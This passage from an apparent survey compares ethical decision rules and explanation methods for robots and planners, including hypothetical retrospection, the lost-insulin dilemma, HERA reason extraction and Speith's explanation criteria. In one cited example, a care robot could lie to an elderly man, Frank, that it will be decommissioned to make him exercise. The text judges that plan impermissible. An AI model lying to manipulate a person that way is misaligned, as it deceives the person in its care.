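Optimism works well between agents with the same values because both aim for the outcomes that are best for them both. A random partner doesn't aim for anything, so an optimist often takes a risk for a result that doesn't happen. Consistent regret does better with a random partner because it limits how much the agent can lose by guessing wrong. It also does slightly better when two agents use the same method but want different things.

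The better rule therefore depends on the scenario, and it isn't always the more complex one. Optimism takes one sentence to state, and it beats consistent regret by more than 11 points when the agents share their values. A hospital could reasonably use optimism for a team of identical robots and a regret-based rule for robots that work among visitors.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) similarly argue in *Bounded Morality* that an agent with limited computing power must trade off how many parties it considers against how deeply it reasons about their interactions. The paper treats deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics as efficient strategies for different demands rather than rival accounts of moral truth.

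In Parker's simulation, coordination mattered more than the choice of rule. When the two agents had the same values, a central planner that chose both their actions averaged 48.5 points, compared with 33.2 for two optimists. Under the simulation's weights, each of the sixteen pairs of actions has a one in eight chance of being worth the full 50 points, so on average two pairs are. The optimists may have scored lower because they could not communicate and sometimes aimed for different pairs.

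Parker describes the experiment as preliminary. The plans have only one step and the world is completely random, whereas people in a real corridor usually step aside for a robot. A hospital therefore can't use the averages to determine which method would work best on its wards.

### Judging a choice by its possible outcomes

None of these rules uses probabilities. A car using a pessimistic rule would stay at the junction even if the chance of the other car moving were one in a million. Expected utility does use probabilities, but it requires measuring everything that matters on a single scale.

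The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed hypothetical retrospection as an alternative. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each way things might turn out and asks whether the choice was defensible, given what they knew at the time. The basic rule in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) is to choose an option that is morally acceptable from all of these viewpoints.

Kolker and colleagues' 2023 paper retells an example of Hansson's in which someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and win, they have nothing to regret. If they lose, they get nothing, but they can still defend the choice because an even chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple. If they take the apple, they give up that chance for very little. They should toss the coin, because it is the only choice they can defend whatever the outcome.

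Hansson avoids the word "regret" for this test because people often regret things they could not have foreseen. *Negative retrospection* instead means judging in hindsight that the reasoning behind a decision was flawed. The test always compares options, because choosing one means rejecting the others.

Because nobody can examine every possible future, Hansson advises looking for the most probable developments that would be hardest to defend, and following each one far enough to include everything morally relevant. A hospital considering a new robot might start with a patient's likely fall on the ward, and would have to follow it through to the patient's recovery.

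Hansson also explains the flaws in the usual alternatives. Expected utility requires an exchange rate between goods such as apples and holidays, but it is unclear that 1,001 apples make a better offer than 1,000 when the other option is a holiday. Absolute bans and risk thresholds have the same problems as the strict rankings described earlier, and a threshold that rises with the expected benefits starts to turn the ban into a form of utilitarianism.

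### Arguments and attacks

In the 2023 paper, Kolker and colleagues give a step-by-step method for comparing outcomes, which Hansson did not. They treat each possible outcome as the source of an argument, and each argument has the form "from this starting point, it was acceptable to take this action, which led to these consequences with this probability."

Arguments for different actions can then attack each other. An argument from outcome $b_1$ of action $a_1$ attacks an argument from outcome $b_2$ of action $a_2$ if the answer to both of these *critical questions* is yes:

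1. Did $b_2$ violate a moral theory that $b_1$ did not?
2. Was $a_2$ more likely than $a_1$ to violate that theory?

For utilitarianism, the questions are whether $b_1$ had higher utility than $b_2$, and whether $a_1$ had higher expected utility than $a_2$. The first is needed to show that there is something to complain about, and the second to show that the decision-maker could have foreseen it. Losing the coin toss is a worse outcome than having an apple, but the toss had higher expected utility, so the attack fails.

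Kolker and colleagues test this on a library's recommendation system. A student logs on the night before an exam, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but would use the others' data without their consent. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out.

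The chance of passing after a recommendation is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, compared with 0.3 without one. If passing is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the system recommends the book. It still recommends the book if the other students finding out is worth −1, because the expected utility is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49. If their finding out is worth −5, the expected utility falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below 0.3, and the system does not recommend the book.

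These verdicts match expected utility because, when utility is the only theory, nothing can attack the option with the highest expected utility, as no alternative had better prospects. Every other option has at least one outcome that is open to attack. The procedure therefore makes the same choices as expected utility unless the designer adds another theory or changes how utilities compare.

When Kolker and colleagues add a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book violates it, so none is fully defensible. If the system keeps quiet, the student has a 70% chance of failing, which is open to attack under the utilitarian theory. The student also has a 30% chance of not failing, which is fully defensible, so the system keeps quiet.

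### The lost insulin

The 2025 planner by Kolker and colleagues applies the same procedure to policies. Each argument now comes from a history, a complete sequence of states and actions the policy might produce. It can also rank moral theories or treat them as equal.

Its main example is an established ethical dilemma. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more. His neighbour Carla has insulin at home, but Hal does not have permission to enter her house and take it. In the small version, his next delivery is two hours away. Each hour he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying. If he steals the insulin at once, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

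Each death counts as −10. The expected utilities of always waiting and of stealing at once are:

$$EU(\text{wait}) = (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6)(-10) = -8.4$$
$$EU(\text{steal}) = 0.15(-10) + 0.15(-10) + 0.1(-20) = -5$$

Stealing has the better prospects, so under utilitarianism only its arguments can attack. They attack the two histories in which Hal waits and dies, because stealing could have led to both people living. The possible attacks are:

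| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Attack from utility | Attack from a ban on stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives both hours | 0.16 | No | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
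| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | No | Yes |

The planner gives each policy a score called *non-acceptability*, and a lower score is better. For policy $\pi$,

$$N(\pi) = \sum_h P(h)\, n(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of history $h$ and $n(h)$ is the number of theories that attack it. Under utility alone, stealing scores 0 and waiting scores 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84, so Hal steals. If the designer adds an equally ranked ban on stealing, the ban attacks every outcome of stealing, even the one in which both people live. Stealing now scores 1.0 and waiting still scores 0.84, so Hal waits.

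This calculation counts each theory once per outcome, as Kolker and colleagues describe in their text and as the scores in their diagram require. Their formula instead counts every attacking argument. All three waiting arguments attack each stealing argument, so the formula would give stealing a score of 3.0.

Waiting wins either way here, but the two ways of counting can lead to different decisions. Suppose the designer divides "both live" into four outcomes according to how Carla reacts to the theft. Each would attack the histories in which Hal waits and dies, so the printed formula would raise the score for waiting to 4 × 0.84 = 3.36. Stealing would then win, even though the probabilities of death and the moral theories had not changed. Counting each theory once avoids this.

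### Combining moral theories

Ranking the theories changes the result. An attack has no effect if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack. Stealing scores 0 if utility ranks above the ban, so Hal steals, but if the ban ranks higher, waiting scores 0 and he waits. With strict ranks, the planner settles this case much as the ordered-values model would, although it can use probabilities to do so.

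Theories with equal rank can conflict without being measured on a common scale. Kolker and colleagues criticise expected utility for needing such a scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which many people would reject. Their planner does not need a number for how bad a theft is relative to a death.

The drawback is that the score does not reflect how serious a violation is. If a thousand people would die in place of Hal, with the same probabilities, waiting would still score 0.84 and stealing 1.0, so the planner would still recommend waiting. In this two-policy comparison, utility can never outweigh an equally ranked ban, because stealing always scores at least 1.0 and waiting scores at most 1.0, even if waiting is certain to lead to disaster. People who rank the two theories equally might not expect this.

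Another difficulty arises with the care robot described earlier, which can rescue one patient now or recharge for two probable emergencies. When the planner considers only utility, it makes the robot leave, just as expected utility does. If we add an equally ranked duty not to abandon a patient who needs resuscitation, leaving scores 1.0. Staying has an 80% chance of leading to two deaths, each assigned a utility of −100, and a 20% chance of leading to none. It gets the lower score, 0.8, so the robot stays.

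If we instead assign +100 to each rescue, staying always yields 100, while leaving can yield 200. Utility now attacks every outcome of staying, and both policies score 1.0. The difference in expected utility is 60 in both versions, but the scores change because the first critical question compares outcomes that depend on different chance events. For example, it compares a quiet night after the robot stays to a night with two emergencies after it leaves.

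Kolker and colleagues acknowledge related problems in the 2023 paper. Directly incompatible theories can lead to what they call "worst of both worlds" solutions. The 2023 version also lets designers put utilities into classes, so that any holiday outranks any number of apples. This avoids setting an exchange rate between the two, but it would also justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. A strict ranking of values has the same problem with small risks.

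### A larger test

The 2025 experiment expands the insulin case. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and time passes in ten-minute steps. At each step without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. On the way to Carla's house, there is a 20% chance that someone catches Hal and forces him to wait. Once inside, he can search for the insulin and leave money for it. A large sum has a 70% chance of covering the cost, and a small sum has a 10% chance.

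This produces 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues treat Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as separate theories and try several rankings:

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait at home | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on stealing without compensation, with Carla below them | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

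The first score seems to be above zero because of the histories in which Carla dies. It falls to zero when Carla's welfare ranks lower, even though Hal's prospects are the same. Kolker and colleagues instead suggest that the first score is above zero because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway.

The ban on stealing made Hal wait in the small case, but here he tries to steal despite it, probably because he usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything. The ban adds 0.237 − 0.109 = 0.128 to the score, which is the probability that Hal survives two steps and avoids capture (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). In the small case, the same policy always led to theft, so the ban added 1.0. An "absolute" ban therefore carries less weight in this planner when the agent is likely to fail before breaking it.

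Compensation seems to lower the score, but Carla's welfare is also ranked below Hal's in the last row, so that row's score is not directly comparable with 0.237. The arithmetic suggests, though, that the row may reflect equal ranks. A 30% chance that the money fails to cover the cost would reduce the ban's contribution to 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038, for a total of 0.109 + 0.038 = 0.147.

Kolker and colleagues say that stealing is the intuitive choice when Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally, since Hal's life is at greater risk. The experiment shows that the planner responds to changes in theories and ranks. But it covers only one dilemma and doesn't compare the planner's verdicts with other people's judgments.

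The planner can also pursue ordinary goals within a budget. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an investment system that keeps donating to charity because each donation is morally good, until the business goes bankrupt. To prevent this, the planner discards policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget. From the rest, it chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, using cost to break ties. Because its policies can depend on the time as well as the state, the system could donate for a while and then return to its business goals.

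### Cost and explainability

The planner first searches for policies for which no alternative is better on one consideration and at least as good on all the others. It then generates and compares arguments from every history of these policies. In the insulin experiment, this took 44 to 59 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop.

Larger problems could take far longer. If each action has two possible results, a policy with twenty steps can have 2²⁰ histories, or about a million. Comparing every history of one such policy with every history of another would mean about a trillion checks. Kolker and colleagues expect both time and memory to grow exponentially, and they recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny. They suggest that looking only a few steps ahead, or sampling some of the histories, might make larger problems manageable. However, sampling could miss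 a rare outcome that would be very hard to defend.

They also say that the approach has "potential for explainability", because an inquiry could reproduce the arguments behind a decision. The 2023 paper makes a similar case, arguing that the critical questions resemble the way people challenge and defend choices. Neither paper tests this on people. Even the small insulin case with the ban produces seven arguments and fourteen attacks between them, whereas naming the deciding value could explain the ordered-values model's choice.

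## How explanations are generated from ethical plans

The ordered-values model can explain a choice by reporting the value that decided it. Most other planners need a second program to work out which facts the finished decision depended on. One test of such a program is *fidelity*, meaning how closely its explanations match the process that produced the decision. A low-fidelity explanation may sound sensible but give a reason that played no part in the choice.

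### Extracting reasons from a moral principle

*Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) presents an explanation procedure for HERA, a software library that judges actions by moral principles. The procedure takes a principle, written as a logical formula, and a description of the situation that covers the available actions, their effects, and how good or bad each action and effect is. It returns a reason for the verdict.

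The simplest approach would be to recite the whole formula. But even in a trolley problem with one person on each track, the do-no-harm formula contains eight basic statements about what is bad and what causes what. Lindner and Möllney therefore look for small parts of the formula that settle the verdict, using two ideas from logic:

- A *prime implicant* is a minimal set of statements that together guarantee that a formula is true. If any statement is removed, the guarantee fails.
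- A *prime implicate* is a minimal "either … or" statement that has to be true if the formula is true.

When the formula expresses a verdict, its prime implicants supply *sufficient reasons*, which are enough to produce the verdict. Its prime implicates supply *necessary reasons*, without which the verdict would have been different.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, apply this to a plan with three actions, of which the first is good and the other two are bad. For illustration, imagine that a care robot fetches a patient's water ($a_1$), reads her private letters ($a_2$) and lies to her about it ($a_3$). The deontological test permits the plan only if this formula is true:

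$$\neg Bad(a_1) \wedge \neg Bad(a_2) \wedge \neg Bad(a_3)$$

The program then finds the reasons as follows:

1. It checks the formula, which is false because $a_2$ and $a_3$ are bad. The plan is impermissible.
2. It negates the formula to get the condition for being impermissible, $Bad(a_1) \vee Bad(a_2) \vee Bad(a_3)$, where $\vee$ means "or".
3. It finds the prime implicants of this condition. There are three, $\{Bad(a_1)\}$, $\{Bad(a_2)\}$ and $\{Bad(a_3)\}$, since one bad action is enough to rule out a plan.
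4. It discards $\{Bad(a_1)\}$, because fetching water is not bad. The other two are the sufficient reasons.
5. It finds the smallest set that contains at least one fact from each sufficient reason. This is $\{Bad(a_2), Bad(a_3)\}$.

From step 4, the program can report that the plan is impermissible because reading the letters is bad. This is true, but if the designer removed only that action, the plan would still be impermissible because the robot would still lie. From step 5, the program can report that reading the letters and lying are both bad, so the designer knows everything that has to change.

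Krarup and colleagues call the set in step 5 the necessary reasons, although neither fact in it is necessary by itself. The lie would have ruled out the plan even if reading the letters had been fine. By Lindner and Möllney's definition, the necessary reason is that at least one of the two actions is bad. Krarup and colleagues' set, which joins the two facts with "and", is more useful as a list of repairs than as a statement of what the verdict depended on.

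Sufficient reasons can also include facts that people wouldn't think to mention. In the trolley problem with one person on each track, HERA permits the bystander to do nothing under the do-no-harm principle. One sufficient reason is that doing nothing causes neither the death of the first person nor the survival of the second. The survival is included only because the formula would forbid causing it if it were bad. To leave out such facts, Lindner and Möllney adapt an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and look for a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. The explanation is then only that doing nothing does not cause the first person's death.

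However, this kind of reason does not always exist. If pulling the lever kills two people, either death alone is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary. The same is true of the letters and the lie. The method therefore gives its simplest explanations when a plan has a single fault, and has to use longer ones when it has several.

The extracted reasons have high fidelity because they come from the same formula that produced the verdict, but they are only as informative as that formula. Under the deontological principle, HERA's reason for permitting the bystander to do nothing is that doing nothing is not morally bad, which repeats a value the designer entered. Lindner and Möllney also point out that someone who does not know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death makes an action impermissible, a question their program cannot answer. They borrow another objection from the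 philosopher Michael Stocker. If you visited a friend in hospital and said "I came because visiting is not bad", that would be accurate under the principle but quite wrong as a reason.

Finding the reasons can be slow as well. In the 2019 implementation, explaining the trolley verdict under the principle of double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The program lists every prime implicant, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lindner and Möllney expected specialised algorithms to help.

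### Comparing a plan with a suggestion

Extracted reasons explain a verdict on one plan, but people often want to know why the robot did not do something else. To answer this, the ordered-values model needs someone to supply a complete alternative plan. A nurse is more likely to ask "why didn't you wait for me?", which specifies only one action in that plan.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, proposed using the planner to fill in the rest. The program takes a planning problem, the robot's plan, a user's suggestion and a moral principle. The 2022 version works in six steps:

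1. The user asks "why A rather than B?" and chooses a principle. A and B must concern the actions in the plan, such as whether it includes an action or which of two comes first.
2. The program adds B and the principle to the planning problem as constraints.
3. The planner looks for a plan that meets both. If there isn't one, the program drops the principle and tries again with B alone, so that there is still a plan to compare.
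4. The program extracts the reasons why each plan is permissible or impermissible.
5. It combines the reasons into a contrastive explanation.
6. The user can accept the answer or ask again with a different suggestion or principle.

The program turns each principle into a constraint in a different way. For deontology, it deletes every bad action from the robot's options. For do-no-harm, it adds a marker to each bad fact to record whether the plan produced it, then requires that no bad fact the plan produced holds at the end. Utilitarianism takes more work, because the program has to run the planner on the possible final states one at a time, from best to worst, until it finds a plan that reaches one.

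In Krarup and colleagues' main example, a railway conductor faces the trolley problem and uses a planner that follows the do-no-harm principle. The planner recommends leaving the lever alone, and the conductor asks why it should not be pulled. No plan that includes pulling the lever satisfies the principle, so the program drops the principle to get a plan for comparison. It then explains that refraining is permissible because the man at the lever does not cause the five deaths, while pulling is impermissible because he would cause the one death.

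The conductor is not satisfied and asks again, this time choosing utilitarianism. The program answers that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor decides to pull the lever.

This second answer is less helpful than it looks, because both plans are permissible only because the program judged them by different principles. The answer omits that do-no-harm forbids pulling and utilitarianism forbids refraining. A user who can change the principle at every turn can also keep asking until one allows what they already wanted to do. A fair comparison would judge both plans by the same principle, or show the verdict on each plan under both principles.

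In the 2020 paper's example, a robot looks after an elderly man called Frank, who has become fond of it. To get him to exercise, the robot could beg him, or it could lie that it will be decommissioned unless his health improves. Begging is neutral, but lying is bad in itself. When a moderator compares the two plans under the deontological principle, the explanation is that the plan to lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, while the plan to beg is permissible because begging is not.

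If the robot had planned to lie, this would explain what was wrong with the plan but not why the robot chose it. The planner might have picked the lie only because it was the first plan it found that got Frank to exercise. Krarup and colleagues suggest running their program as a wrapper around an existing planner, which makes it easy to add to systems already in use. But if that planner did not use the principle, the explanation can only assess the plan after it has been chosen. In the railway example, the planner applied do-no-harm from the start, so the first answer gave the actual reason for refraining.

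### Reading reasons from arguments

The hypothetical retrospection planner compares policies by generating arguments and attacks, which provide material for an explanation. Each attack includes the outcome under criticism, a better outcome that another policy could have led to, the moral theory that ranks it higher, and the fact that the other policy had better prospects under that theory. These parts could form an explanatory sentence, though Kolker and colleagues do not present a finished one.

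In one history of the lost-insulin case, for example, Hal waits and dies in the first hour. The attack on that history becomes the explanation "if Hal waits and dies, the decision will be hard to defend, because taking the insulin could have saved both of them and had the better expected outcome."

A failed attack also provides a reason. For example, if Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway, someone might object that he could have survived by waiting. The reply is that taking the insulin had better prospects, so he would be right to make the same choice again.

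In their 2023 paper, Kolker and colleagues describe this kind of exchange as a short dialogue. A critic complains that another action would not have broken some principle, and the decision-maker replies that the other action was more likely to break a different one. This doesn't quite match the procedure, because the second critical question concerns the probability of breaking the same principle. A concern about a different principle produces a separate attack in the other direction, and the original criticism still stands unless a ranking overrules it. An explanation based on the dialogue could therefore lead a listener to think the planner had answered an objection when it had only weighed it against another.

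The 2023 program can also use words in place of exact probabilities. It follows a scale that Sherman Kent developed for intelligence reports, in which "probable" means about 75%, give or take 12 points. Hal's 84% chance of dying if he waits falls within that range, so an explanation could describe his death as probable. The drawback is that people understand such words differently, a problem Kent's scale was meant to address.

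A ranking of values can shorten an explanation based on arguments. *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* illustrates this with the same dilemma. One argument says that Hal is justified in taking the insulin to save his life, and another that he owes Carla compensation for her property. If life ranks above property, both arguments can hold, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. If he is too poor to pay, he may still take it.

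Ranking life above property no longer helps when someone argues that Hal is putting Carla's life in danger, because there is now a life on each side. Under the paper's solution, Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. The resulting explanation gives a reason, that life matters more than property, and a condition, that Carla gets her insulin back in time. It is still short, even though it rests on several arguments.

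In these examples, a person wrote the arguments or the rules for generating them. The system in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) instead learns a graph of arguments from examples of choices between two outcomes. It explains a choice by listing the arguments that defend it. One explanation consists of "saved=yes", which stands for the choice itself, along with "legal=yes" and "kids=same". The listener still has to work out what these labels mean and why they matter. The graph agreed with 98.4% of the choices in a test set, but this does not establish that whoever made the choices had the same reasons.

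### Tracing goals and penalties

Two methods from 2026 explain agents that plan in other ways. The agents in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) are programs with beliefs about their situation, desires (goals they want to achieve) and intentions (plans they have committed to). An agent's options form a tree, with a goal at the top, ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the bottom.

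To explain an action, the program starts at that action and works up the tree. It collects the goals the action served, the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out other options, and the *valuings*, which are preferences between options that were all available.

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use the kitchen, which requires a staff card, a colleague's office, if Ann is there, or a shop, if it has money. The agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it picked up its own card, it gives six facts:

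- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent picked up its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the explanation keeps only the facts that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Either card leads to kitchen coffee, so the program leaves out everything that explains the choice of the kitchen. When a question does not name an alternative, the program works out which alternatives were possible and includes every fact relevant to at least one of them.

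Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten facts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. A large and complicated agent can therefore give short answers, as long as people ask narrow questions. But if the alternative is badly chosen, the explanation can leave out the fact that the listener needs. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot explains why it turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The answer omits that the pancake was ready to turn, because this would also have been true if the robot had tossed it.

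The trace follows the same tree the agent used to act, so it is highly faithful. It includes moral reasons only if the designer put them in the tree. The agent's preference for its own card might reflect a rule against borrowing without permission, or just convenience, and the basic explanation does not show which. Winikoff notes that designers can add the effects of each option on the agent's values, which would let the program explain the preference too.

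*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. The agents are "policy-aware", where a policy is a rule of conduct rather than a rule for choosing an action in each state. Breaking a policy incurs a penalty, and the agent looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty.

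Their example is a program that schedules nurses under twenty such rules. Understaffing a shift costs 5 points plus 1 for every missing nurse. Failing to give a nurse two consecutive days off costs 3, and so does ignoring a nurse's preference. To explain part of a schedule, the program does the following:

1. It takes a question from a template, such as why Zelda has 3 February off.
2. It adds a constraint that reverses this part of the schedule, so Zelda can't have that day off.
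3. It runs the solver again.
4. It looks up the penalties in the new schedule and prints the text attached to each broken rule.

In Zelda's case, the program answers that any other schedule would break the rule that her first day off should be a Saturday. When asked why a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, it answers that this would have forced Yanni, who prefers days, to work that night.

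The second answer is weaker than the first. Howard has no preferences, so the solver has to search through everyone else's. If it seems stuck after five seconds, the program stops it and uses the best schedule found so far. The program adds a note that other schedules might break different rules, so Yanni's part in the explanation is arbitrary. The answer still begins with the claim that all possible schedules would break a rule, even though the solver has not checked them all.

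Because penalties add up, a list of broken rules can also leave out the main reason for a choice. Leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6 penalty points, while ignoring three preferences adds 9. If these were the only options, the program would understaff the shift. Its explanation would list the three preferences that full staffing would override, but a manager would also need the point totals to see why those preferences outweighed a missing nurse. The ordered-values model avoids this problem by ranking values instead of adding up penalties.

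### Two explanations of the insulin choice

The ordered-values model and hypothetical retrospection can be compared directly on the small version of the lost-insulin case. Hal can wait two hours for his delivery or take Carla's insulin now. To keep the comparison fair, assume that both models rank the two lives above a ban on stealing.

The ordered-values model requires each plan to have one certain result, so a designer has to simplify. The natural choice is to use the most probable result, which is that Hal dies if he waits and that both live if he takes the insulin. The plans then differ at the first level of values, and the explanation is:

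> Hal should take the insulin instead of waiting, because he will live if he takes it and die if he waits.

Hypothetical retrospection reaches the same verdict with the full probabilities. An explanation that covers the attacks and the ranking would be:

> Hal should take the insulin instead of waiting. If he waits, he has an 84% chance of dying. That result would be hard to defend, because taking the insulin could have saved both lives and had the better expected outcome. Taking it is theft, but lives matter more than the ban on stealing.

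The first explanation cites two facts, which are the results of the two plans. The second cites five: the risk of waiting, the possibility of saving both lives, the better expected outcome, the theft and the ranking. The program produces the first explanation by comparing one history of each plan. For the second, it compares each of three possible outcomes of waiting with each of four possible outcomes of taking the insulin, for a total of twelve pairs.

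The shorter explanation is perfectly faithful to the model that produced it, but it is wrong about Hal's situation. He has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits, and if he takes the insulin there is a 40% chance that at least one person will die. Carla would probably want to know that her risk of dying is 25%. The hypothetical retrospection planner could add that figure on request, but the simplified ordered-values model does not contain it.

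A designer could repair this by calculating the risks in advance and giving the ordered-values model a fact such as "Hal is more likely than not to die". The explanation would then be that waiting makes Hal's death more likely than not and taking the insulin doesn't, which is short and true. But someone has to calculate the risks and choose the threshold, and the explanation would mention neither step.

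The gap between the models widens if the two lives and the ban on stealing all have equal rank. In the simplified ordered-values model, taking the insulin satisfies two values, Hal's life and Carla's. Waiting also satisfies two, Carla's life and the ban, so neither of the model's orderings prefers one plan to the other. Hypothetical retrospection, with utility and the ban ranked equally, recommends waiting:

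> Hal should wait, because waiting is less likely to be open to criticism. Saving lives and not stealing count equally here. Taking the insulin is stealing, so it is open to criticism whatever happens next. If he waits, there is an 84% chance that he will die, and waiting would then be open to criticism because taking the insulin had the better expected outcome. But there is a 16% chance that he will live, and then nobody could criticise him for waiting.

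Many listeners would consider this a poor reason to let Hal die. They would be objecting to how the planner scores policies, which the explanation is detailed enough to show.

| | Ordered values, lives first | Hypothetical retrospection, lives first | Hypothetical retrospection, equal ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Take the insulin | Take the insulin | Wait |
| Facts cited | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Pairs of histories compared | 1 | 12 | 12 |
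| What the listener must already understand | That lives come before the ban on stealing | Probability, expected outcomes, and why a bad result can still be defensible | All of these, and why the planner minimises the chance of criticism |

Another writer might divide the sentences differently and count slightly different numbers of facts. The number of comparisons depends less on wording, and it grows quickly as options are added. For example, someone might ask why Hal doesn't wait an hour and take the insulin only if he is still alive. In the ordered-values model, this adds a third plan, so comparing every pair of plans takes three comparisons. In hypothetical retrospection, the new policy has five possible histories, because Hal either dies in the first hour or survives and the theft ends in one of the four ways already listed. Comparing all three policies then takes 12 + 15 + 20 = 47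 comparisons between pairs of histories.

A listener does not need to hear about all of those pairs. When lives rank first, the hypothetical retrospection planner could start with a contrastive answer as short as the other model's, saying that Hal would probably die if he waited and that taking the insulin had the better prospects. It could mention the theft and the ranking only if somebody objected. When the ranks are equal, the explanation is harder to shorten. "Because taking the insulin is theft" would wrongly suggest that the planner ranks property above Hal's life, and correcting that impression requires most of the longer explanation.

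## How ease of explanation is judged

An explanation takes work both for the program that produces it and for the person who has to understand it. People who claim that one ethical planning model is easier to explain than another often treat these two kinds of work as the same. For example, Grandi and colleagues call the ordered-values model's explanations easy for people to understand, but their argument for this is about how the program compares two plans.

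### Work for the machine and work for the listener

The simplest measure of the machine's work is the computing time an explanation adds to the decision. A second is the number of extra planning problems the program has to build and solve. To answer "why didn't you wait for me?", for example, it has to run the planner again with waiting as a requirement. A third is the number of candidate reasons the program generates before it picks which to report. For the plan in which a care robot fetches water, reads a patient's letters and lies about it, the program generates three candidates and keeps two.

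For the listener, we can count the facts in the explanation and the unfamiliar concepts that someone would have to teach first. Both are easy to count, but a short explanation in everyday words can still leave people with the wrong idea. It is more informative to check whether they can predict what the system will do next. One possible measure is the gain in correct predictions:

$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

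Here $A_{\text{with}}$ is the share of new scenarios in which people who have read an explanation correctly predict the model's verdict, and $A_{\text{without}}$ is the share for people who have seen only its earlier verdicts. If the shares are 80% and 55%, the gain is 25 percentage points. Both shares matter because people may predict the model's verdicts well without an explanation if those verdicts match their own moral views. The gain would then be small even though the model is easy to understand.

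A utilitarian planner's explanation can be easy to understand even when the search behind it is long. The trolley problem that Krarup and colleagues use has three yes-or-no facts, so there are at most eight final states to try, from best to worst. No plan reaches the best two, in which all six people live, so the search moves to the third, which is the result of pulling the lever. With twenty facts there would be over a million states, and in the worst case the program would have to run the planner on every one. However long the search takes, the listener hears only that saving five lives is better than saving one.

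With hypothetical retrospection, explanations can be much harder to read than to produce. By the time the planner has chosen a policy, it has already generated the arguments for and against it, so printing them takes almost no extra work.

| Explanation | Extra work for the machine | What the listener receives |
|---|---|---|
| Why the plan with the letters and the lie is impermissible | Three candidate reasons | The names of two bad actions |
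| Why a plan is best for a utilitarian, with twenty facts | Up to about a million runs of the planner | One comparison of two outcomes |
| Full record of the small insulin case with a ban on stealing | Almost none | Seven arguments and fourteen attacks |

How much the machine's computation matters depends on the setting. Lindner and Möllney's program needed several minutes to explain a verdict under double effect, which is too long for a nurse at a bedside but trivial for an inquiry after an accident. Faster hardware and better algorithms can shorten the delay, but they don't make an explanation with fourteen attacks easier for a listener to follow.

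### Comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability

Speith argued for three criteria for good explanations in *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022), at a time when researchers had many evaluation methods and no agreement on which were right. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, defines them in terms of the information that an explanation provides:

- *Comprehensibility*: the people who receive the information can understand it.
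- *Fidelity*: the information can simplify or leave out details of how the system decided, but it cannot include falsehoods.
- *Assessability*: the information lets people check whether the system has some property they care about, such as safety or fairness.

One of Speith's examples shows why the last two matter. Two hiring systems rank an applicant called April last, one because she has bad grades and no experience, and the other because she is a Black woman. Their outputs for April are identical, so a manager can find the discrimination only with information that is faithful to each system and relevant to fairness.

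An explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. Speith rated nine existing tools, mostly for explaining image classifiers, and only one did well on all three criteria. For instance, a tool that reports how a decision would change if one input changed is easy to understand. But Speith rated its fidelity as poor, because it can show that an input and a decision vary together without showing why the system made that decision.

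The ordered-values model is easier to understand, at least when each level contains only a few values. As the insulin explanations showed, listeners have to understand more before they can follow an answer from hypothetical retrospection.

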